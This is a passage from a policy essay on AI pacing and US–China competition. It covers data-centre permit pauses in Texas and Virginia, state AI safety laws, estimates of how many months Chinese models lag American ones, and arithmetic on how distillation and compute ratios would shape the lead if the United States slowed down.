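Some readers replied that Heninger had left out the technologies that governments failed to stop, which tend to be easier to make in secret and with few resources. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes the opposite bias in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He argues that people remember the failures of arms control but know little about the weapons that nobody built. For example, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Counting cases won't settle the matter,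 since anyone can lengthen either list by choosing examples. It is more useful to ask why restraint held in some cases and not in others.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that a local ban lasts only as long as competitors allow. He told 80,000 Hours that a new technology only opens a door, but "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries. That ended in 1853, when an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon to force the country to trade. Japan then set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

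Japan held back for two hundred years, which is hardly a failure, but it was an island far from the industrial powers. Dafoe's argument implies that a country acting alone can't hold back for long without being overtaken if a rival is only months behind.

### Data centres and state safety laws

In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline accompanying DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). Texas had gone further on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first group study of large new users and stopped approving power for data centres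 of 75 MW or more.

On September 21, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. His stated concerns were the reliability and security of the grid, household bills and water, and did not include the danger of AI itself (The National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

The permits resumed in mid-November, but The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended.

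Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reports an estimated 474 gigawatts (GW) of requests, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Many of these requests will not result in projects. When ERCOT sorted them in September, it put only 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the study. Developers often apply in several places before choosing one, so counting applications would exaggerate both what Texas loses from the pause and what other places gain.

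So far, the observed effect is a delay in Texas. The claim that projects will move elsewhere is still a prediction, though the Johor case makes it plausible. It will take more than a few months to see whether companies cancel Texas sites and build the same capacity elsewhere. If they do, many will probably choose another American state, and the United States as a whole will lose little. American companies can also train their models in data centres they build abroad. Local pauses would slow the American industry as a whole only if they spread so widely that companies ran out of suitable sites, which would be spillover rather than displacement.

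Opponents of state safety laws make a similar prediction about developers. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so moving away would not exempt anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the prediction was never directly tested.

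A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there is less than a year of experience with one fairly light law. Developers staying in California under SB 53 wouldn't prove that they would have stayed under SB 1047, and any that left might have gone because of taxes or housing costs.

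Still, there is reason to doubt that such laws will cause an exodus, because a company that moved its headquarters would still have customers in California. Refusing to sell a model in the state would be a more effective way to avoid a strict law, but it would be costly.

### What decides the outcome for frontier AI

An activity moves most easily when its inputs can move too. Some of the inputs to frontier AI are very mobile, because engineers can emigrate and a finished model is easy to copy. Advanced chips are less mobile. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the most advanced machines for making them. Heninger argues that AI is easier to regulate because several stages of the supply chain depend on so few companies and because leading models need so much compute. But this helps only if the restriction covers chips. If American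 companies stopped training large models but US chipmakers could still sell to anyone, the chips those companies would have bought could go to their foreign competitors.

The number of others who can do the work also matters. If one American company stopped, several others could quickly serve its customers, so $r$ would probably be high. If all of them stopped, Chinese companies would be the main candidates to take over the frontier, since they have their own staff and models, though less compute. Having so few developers makes an agreement easier to imagine, as it did for the biologists at Asilomar, but companies under commercial pressure may find it harder to keep.

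The incentive to keep developing AI is the least encouraging part of the comparison with technologies that countries have given up. According to Maas, countries have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which developers can sell at every stage. AI Impacts adds that many people have already built their careers on AI, and that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine.

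Restraint can survive a strong incentive to abandon it if other countries share the worry behind it. Chinese authorities punished He Jiankui under their own rules, without any American threat. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, didn't think biological weapons were too dangerous to keep. Grace observes that countries with different cultures have often settled on similar precautions, and takes this as evidence that caution can be shared across countries.

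These features suggest that the effect of restrictions depends on their scale. A county that bans data centres will mostly send them elsewhere, while a state safety law is more likely to change how developers behave than where they work. If a nationwide US halt covered chips as well as training, $r$ could be well below one, at least for some years. How far below depends mainly on what Chinese developers can do without American companies ahead of them, and on whether the Chinese government wants to build the same thing.

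## Whether China is racing, and how far behind it is

The replacement premise holds only if a competitor is both willing and able to build frontier AI without the Americans. People often misread the evidence about what Chinese companies can do, but it is better than the evidence about what those companies and their government want.

### What Chinese officials and companies want

Official Chinese policy is mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its targets for the take-up of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) are more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It also covers improving the underlying models, but it has no deadline for superintelligence. Xi's July speech in Shanghai, his most substantive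 on AI so far according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, stressed open source and developing countries.

China's interest in applications doesn't mean that it would stop if the United States did. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hinder good AI governance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports his reply and a prediction by Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, that American companies won't really slow down and only want others to. American politicians say much the same about China. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy for Trivium, thinks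 that Beijing takes the risks seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but won't accept that Chinese progress is the problem.

China has rejected a slowdown, but that doesn't mean it is racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative of an ASI race". It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and says that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to build ASI first. In 2024, by contrast, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Common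 Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further than the paper and calls the Chinese threat a performance by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular industry. Those executives and officials do benefit from the story, but it could still be true.

The evidence against Rendall and colleagues comes mostly from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a starting point and the goal was superintelligence. Wu was also selling cloud computing, so some of this was marketing, as it is when American executives make similar claims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that his company's goal is AGI.

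ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes a personal blog post from September 2026 in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", because other companies' models would develop just the same if he slacked off. He also wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu thus accepts both that others will build AI regardless and that it matters who leads, but he sees an American company as the dangerous rival. He was not speaking for DeepSeek, which neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. Chinese media, including a state-owned outlet, covered the post sympathetically, and most online comments supported him.

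Rendall and colleagues' argument is therefore better supported for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies, and they cite a 2025 NBC News report on growing Chinese talk of superintelligence. The replacement premise doesn't require a race to superintelligence anyway. A company that wants to sell better models will keep improving them whatever its government thinks about AGI. The government's aims matter more for who would fund frontier research if the Americans stopped. A state that wants AI in its factories can let others make the expensive discoveries and adopt them later, whereas one that wanted to reach superintelligence first could not wait for others. Chinese policy currently looks closer to the first approach, though Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if Beijing comes to believe it is in a race.

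### What the estimates of the lead measure

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that took different tests. It then calculates how long Chinese developers took to match American models' earlier scores. NDTV reports a similar comparison on cyber tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one leading Chinese model in five fields, including software development and mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes the results. The website Arena asks users to vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Global Times (2026) gives the gap between American and Chinese models in Arena's ratings, taken from Stanford University's AI Index.

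| What was compared | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best American and best Chinese models, on Epoch's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Best closed and best open-weight models, on Epoch's index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models, on cyber tasks (AISI) | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
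| Top American and Chinese models, by users' votes (Arena) | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |

Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it is not strictly about China. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Most leading Chinese companies publish their weights, but so do some American and French companies, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. The four-month figure also covers a shorter period than the seven-month average.

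Averages also leave out a lot of detail. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That put it above OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months before, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before, so it lagged by between five and eight months. Even that estimate is uncertain, because Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later as one of the strongest models of its time, scored 158, within that margin.

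AISI's estimate covers hacking, which governments worry about, but a model can be nearer the frontier in hacking than in science. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in CAISI's evaluation were also uneven. It nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was closer to the older GPT-5 in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. It also did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. According to The Decoder, CAISI probably has a political agenda, which is a fair warning about an American government agency that tests Chinese products. But private tests have an advantage, because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

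The Arena figure looks far smaller than the others mainly because it is not a measure of time. Arena turns votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the chance that a user prefers its answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If the better model had 1,500 points, an advantage of 2.7 per cent would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. This result depends only on the difference in points, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predictions but would cut the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. The percentage is therefore almost useless for judging how far behind China is. Users may also ask questions that both models answer well, or prefer a pleasant style, in which case we can't tell from their votes which model could do a week's work for a programmer.

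Percentage scores on ordinary tests have a different flaw. They can't go above 100, so the gap has to shrink as both countries' models approach full marks. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that the American advantage on one language test fell from 17.5 to 0.3 per cent during 2024, but Chinese models were still months behind on Epoch's broader index after 2024. The same caution applies to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, reported by Inc. Russia, that the gap narrowed during 2026 from about 15 per cent early in the year to 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent by the autumn.

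It is harder to say whether the lead is shrinking. AISI found that it had shrunk from between six and ten months, where it stood for most of 2025. CAISI found that it was growing, and an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis showed it roughly steady. Some of this disagreement comes from timing, because the lead narrows when a Chinese company releases a strong model and widens when an American one does. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after several American releases.

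By late November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese scores slightly. Tom's Hardware suggests the lead could now grow to nine months, as Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to copy American models.

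These estimates have limits, but most of those given in months fall between four and eight. 80,000 Hours puts the lead at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts it at six to seven months. ChinaTalk thinks the lead would be about twice as long if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely behind American ones. In January, Matt Sheehan had given a wider range of six to 18 months. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the public lead, although it could easily be wrong by several months on a particular task.

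### What release dates leave out

All the estimates in months rely on release dates, but a company may have a model for some time before releasing it. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it in September. The American lead is four months by release date, but the American company had the capability seven months before the Chinese one. Release dates understate the American lead whenever American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do.

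They have had more reason to do so lately. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built early in 2026, was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, because it is so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports two forecasts of when China would match it. A co-founder of Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, predicted the end of 2026 at the latest, and the think tank IAPS predicted February 2027. Counting from April 2026, when Washington was already struggling to respond to Mythos, the lag would be eight to ten months, longer than most public estimates. These are only forecasts, and the Zhipu co-founder was promoting his own industry.

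Comparisons with "available" models can mislead for the same reason. In the summer of 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that a Chinese open-weight model was "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" (quoted in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*). That could be true even if the American companies had better models they had not released.

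Release dates can also make the American lead look larger than it is. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out their first rules for chatbots. Part of the lead measured in that period was therefore regulatory delay. China has since made approval more routine, though companies must still run many tests on their models, mostly for political content.

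The date a model is completed matters more to anyone worried about a decisive advantage, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and a government might use one for espionage. The release date matters more to customers and to competitors who want to learn from the model's answers.

### Six reasons for thinking that China will catch up anyway

Many Americans believe China is about to overtake the United States in AI, although tests have consistently shown it to be behind. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, traces this belief to six supposed Chinese advantages: talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, open models and diffusion (the spread of AI through the economy). She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the norm.

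China trains many scientists, and some prominent researchers have returned from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. Qian argues that such cases are exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

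These figures are a good answer to fears of a mass return, but they don't count people who never left. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. DeepSeek's small staff is also only partly reassuring, because the company has stayed within months of much larger ones. Qian argues more convincingly that any movement of researchers would be too slow to change who leads during a short period of pacing.

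**Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and AI uses a lot of it. Qian points out that industry takes almost two thirds of China's supply and that China has less electricity per person. The per-person comparison isn't very relevant, because the government could send power to data centres first. Her better argument is that electricity is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Electricity could give China an advantage if it learned to make enough good chips while American data centres were still waiting for grid connections, but that would take years.

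Chinese and American developers pre-train their models on much the same, mostly Western, text, even though the Chinese state collects an enormous amount of information about its citizens and much of the Chinese internet is closed to outsiders. Chinese companies can read the Western internet, only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and the big Chinese platforms have little incentive to share data even with each other.

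Raw data also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training will take 7 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67 per cent in early 2024. The share for post-training, in which developers improve a model with specialised examples and exercises, would rise from 5 to 55 per cent over the same period. China's industry for producing these examples and exercises is at an early stage. Surveillance footage may help improve surveillance systems, but it seems unlikely to teach a model to write software.

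**Commercialisation.** Chinese companies compete hard on price. According to Global Times, in autumn 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for its Claude Opus 5.5. Customers may reasonably prefer the cheaper model for routine work. But by 80,000 Hours' count, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which leaves them less to spend on chips and staff. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a chatbot with about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

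**Open models.** Of the six, this is China's most convincing success. Trivium China says that about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are based on Chinese ones. Stanford HAI, a university institute, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market. Free models also appeal to governments that fear losing access to American services, because nobody can take back a model they have already downloaded. This may give China real influence over how other countries use AI. But people often choose these models because they are free and easy to adapt, so their popularity doesn't show that they are the most capable. American companies can use them too. The Decoder notes that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

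China may also put AI to work faster. In a version of this argument published by Harvard Kennedy School, spreading AI through the physical economy takes willing local governments, state investors and manufacturers who will try out robots on their factory floors, and leading in language models doesn't produce any of these. The political scientist Jeff Ding calls the contest a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI, according to *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026). He may be right, but this is a poor reason to refuse to slow frontier development, because American hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing models while AI companies worked more slowly on the next ones. The AI Plus targets, which people sometimes cite as proof of Chinese success, are only what the government hopes to achieve.

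Qian shows that none of the six is likely to wipe out the American lead within a few months, but not that the lead is comfortable. She reads Epoch's index as evidence that China is nowhere close to catching up, while the China scholar Samm Sacks told The Korea Times that the gap is "narrow and fragile". They may still agree about the facts, since a half-year lead is long if nothing irreversible happens during it but short if a government plans to use most of it for safety work.

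### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should widen its lead so that it would then have room to slow down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they favoured that they thought a larger lead was always better.

David Sacks's statements fit her suspicion. In 2025 he told Fox Business that the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead" in AI models. Later, according to 80,000 Hours, he put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". His estimate had grown by about three months, but he was no more willing to slow down. Bessent says, in a clip played on a Brookings podcast, that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead. Officials can reasonably want to extend a lead that is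 already long. But if no lead would be long enough for them, its size is not what stops them from accepting a slowdown.

Something similar happened in the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that it was also ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but his evidence came from secret aerial photographs that he could not publish. By September 1961, with the help of the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between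 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

The mistakes resemble those on Qian's list, since Americans assumed that the Soviet Union had already built what it could build and said it was building. The air force and the missile makers also stood to gain if the threat looked large, as AI companies that want lighter regulation do now. But the comparison is imperfect, because anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile, and most American officials already believe that the United States is ahead. They fear losing a lead of months, which could disappear much faster than the Soviet Union could build hundreds of launchers. American estimates don't always exaggerate the threat, either. American intelligence had thought that the Soviet Union would most likely need until 1953 to test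 its first atomic bomb, but it did so in August 1949.

Kennedy's government knew by the end of 1961 that there was no missile gap and that the United States was far ahead, but it kept building and eventually settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union was now aware that the Americans knew how weak it was. In 1962 it put medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference, and then began a long build-up of its own.

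## What an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI

The speed premise is that the United States can keep its lead only by not slowing down. If the lead is about half a year and the Americans give up more progress than that, Chinese companies will pass them, provided they keep improving at the same rate whatever the Americans do. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. The paper separates what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. If the American contribution is large, an American slowdown would slow China too.

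### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls all these gains "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

The best-documented form of drafting is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on the answers of a finished one. This saves money because American companies now improve their models through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries to solve a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. The developer pays for every attempt, including the failures, while a follower can train on the solutions without paying for the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000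 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Distillation is a common technique. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI sells tools for it. American companies object when rivals distill their models on a large scale without permission. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the industry widely accepts distillation and that the Americans have recast it as theft.

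OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published complaints about distillation, which Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, cited in Senate testimony. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and Chinese developers, about 13 million of them with MiniMax. In September it reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. OpenAI has linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3.

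The accusers made these counts themselves, and the number of messages doesn't measure how much anyone's model improved. But a follower may not need much data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Much of the activity Anthropic describes was aimed at programming, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones. Programming ability matters for safety because a model that programs well can help build its successor.

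A follower also saves effort by learning which methods work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies produced their own within months. A small academic team used limited public information to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Ideas also spread through research papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Even the choice of what to work on can come from the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a person familiar with DeepSeek who said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

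Leading companies also pay high prices for new data and for RL environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains. Suppliers often sell the same materials to others months later for much less, which leaves companies that wait with more money for other things. Spies may also steal research secrets or a model's weights, though nobody outside the companies and governments concerned can say how much this has helped followers.

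American chips are another source of help, but Chinese companies would not lose access to them if American companies slowed down. According to 80,000 Hours, about two thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the limits in the export rules. They also rent American chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

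Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute at the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad, and the median would be just under a quarter of that.

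### How many months drafting is worth

The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, whose reasoning ChinaTalk summarises. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. From how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI finds.

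The agreement is encouraging, but errors in the two steps could cancel out. ChinaTalk's own adjustments also make it less exact. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lead because American companies hold back their best models for longer, and suggests that all forms of drafting together are probably worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. A nine-month lead plus at least 6.5 months from drafting is at least 15.5 months, rather than 13. Either compute gives the Americans a larger advantage than IFP thinks, or one of the adjustments is too big.

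IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down. Each further step in capability requires multiplying compute, so suppose the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. If a sixteenfold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and halving American compute would shorten the lead that compute alone provides by about that much. 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation with having four times as many chips fits the same rule, since two doublings are worth 6.5 months.

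If drafting closes a share $s$ of the gap and American companies have $R$ times as much compute, the lead in months is

$$L = (1 - s) \times 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

With $R = 16$ and $s = 0.5$, this gives the present figure of 6.5 months. The table shows what would happen under these assumptions if American compute fell while Chinese compute stayed the same. It is not a forecast. The last column instead assumes that drafting is worth 6.5 months however small the gap.

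| American compute | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting closes half the gap | Lead if drafting is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The last column probably overstates the loss for large cuts, because a follower has less to learn as it gets closer. For a cut of one half, the loss would be about 1.6 to 3.3 months. That is a substantial part of a half-year lead, but much less than people might expect from halving the most important input.

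### Slowing down by limiting the inputs

ChinaTalk considers two ways in which the United States might slow down. In the first, the government or the companies limit compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. The author expects the United States to lose "a chunk of the US lead" this way, but probably not all of it, because progress grows only with the logarithm of these inputs. Chinese companies also have too few chips to take full advantage of the slowdown, and they would have fewer American advances to learn from.

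An extreme case shows the effect of drafting. Suppose that all American development stopped for six months and that drafting still closed half the gap between the American frontier and what China could build alone. That gap starts at 13 months, so Chinese models start 6.5 months behind. During the halt, China's own progress would shrink the gap to seven months, and Chinese models would then be 3.5 months behind. The American lead would fall by three months. Subtracting the full six months from the lead would have left only half a month.

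On the same assumptions, Chinese companies would need about 13 months to catch up if American progress stopped. A year at half speed would set the Americans back six months, the same as the six-month halt, and would also leave them a lead of 3.5 months. These estimates are somewhat optimistic for the Americans, because Chinese developers would have longer to study the American models already on sale and would probably copy them more completely than they can when a new one appears every few months.

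Limits on automated AI research are harder to assess. Epoch AI thinks the help American companies get from their own models is perhaps noticeable today but not decisive, and that this will probably change within a few years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that having more compute leads to better algorithms, because finding them takes many experiments, and that this effect will strengthen as models do more of the research. If so, each doubling of compute may soon be worth more than 3.25 months.

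Defenders of the speed premise can reasonably object that the logarithmic rule comes from years when people did nearly all the research, so it may understate what the United States would give up by restricting automation. If China refused the same limit, its developers could use automated research to catch up, though with far less compute to run it on. A short restriction would still be less risky than a long one, since compounding gains take time to build up. But nobody knows how much time, and IFP's 13-month figure will probably become less reliable as automation spreads.

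### Slowing down by delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since internal capabilities would grow as fast as before. It expects the true lead to hold roughly steady and perhaps widen, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use. If distillation and similar methods are worth about six months to China and American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

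The same half-the-gap arithmetic shows how delaying releases could widen the lead. After a six-month delay, the newest American models on sale would be six months behind the newest ones inside the companies. Chinese developers working alone would be 13 months behind. Halfway between the two is 9.5 months, so the true lead would have grown by three months. But a comparison of released models would show a lead of only 3.5 months, so officials who judge the race by release dates might wrongly conclude that the policy was failing.

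Delays don't stop every kind of drafting. Employees still talk and change jobs, and spies have more time to steal a model that stays inside the company. Chinese companies could also keep renting American chips. A delay works best when the model is the main thing worth copying and few outsiders have access to it.

ChinaTalk suggests combining delays with limits on inputs. If American compute fell by half and releases came six months later, the true lead would be about 7.9 months by the arithmetic above, slightly more than today's 6.5. I would not put much weight on the decimal.

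American companies would lose revenue in both scenarios, and revenue pays for chips. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose some but doubts that all their customers would switch to Chinese companies. For one thing, demand currently exceeds supply. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power for its customers this year or next, so companies that used less of it for training could sell more access to existing models. Customers who mainly want a low price are more likely to leave, particularly if a delay brings the best Chinese models closer to the best American ones on the market.

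### How far to trust the estimate

Much depends on the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation, but the evidence for that figure is thin. Epoch AI finds that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the savings in compute were several-fold on a set of hard science questions but a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. DeepSeek was also copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' reasoning. Smaller copies also performed worse. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the largest distilled version 72.6 and the smallest 28.9.

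Other estimates are similar or lower. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold shortage of compute but not all of it. According to Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation, which would make distillation worth as little as three months. Kyle Chan says in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. If distillation were worth only three months and the American lead is 6.5 months, Chinese companies would need about 9.5 months, not 13, to catch up once American progress stopped.

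Chinese companies don't all depend equally on distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent companies need it most, because they lack the data that companies like Alibaba get from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba suggests that large companies use distillation too, but not that they couldn't manage without it.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American slowdown would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. Supporters of pacing sometimes say both that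 stopping distillation would lengthen the lead and that a slowdown would deprive China of models to distil. Both can be true, but the less China is able to distil, the less a slowdown would hold it back.

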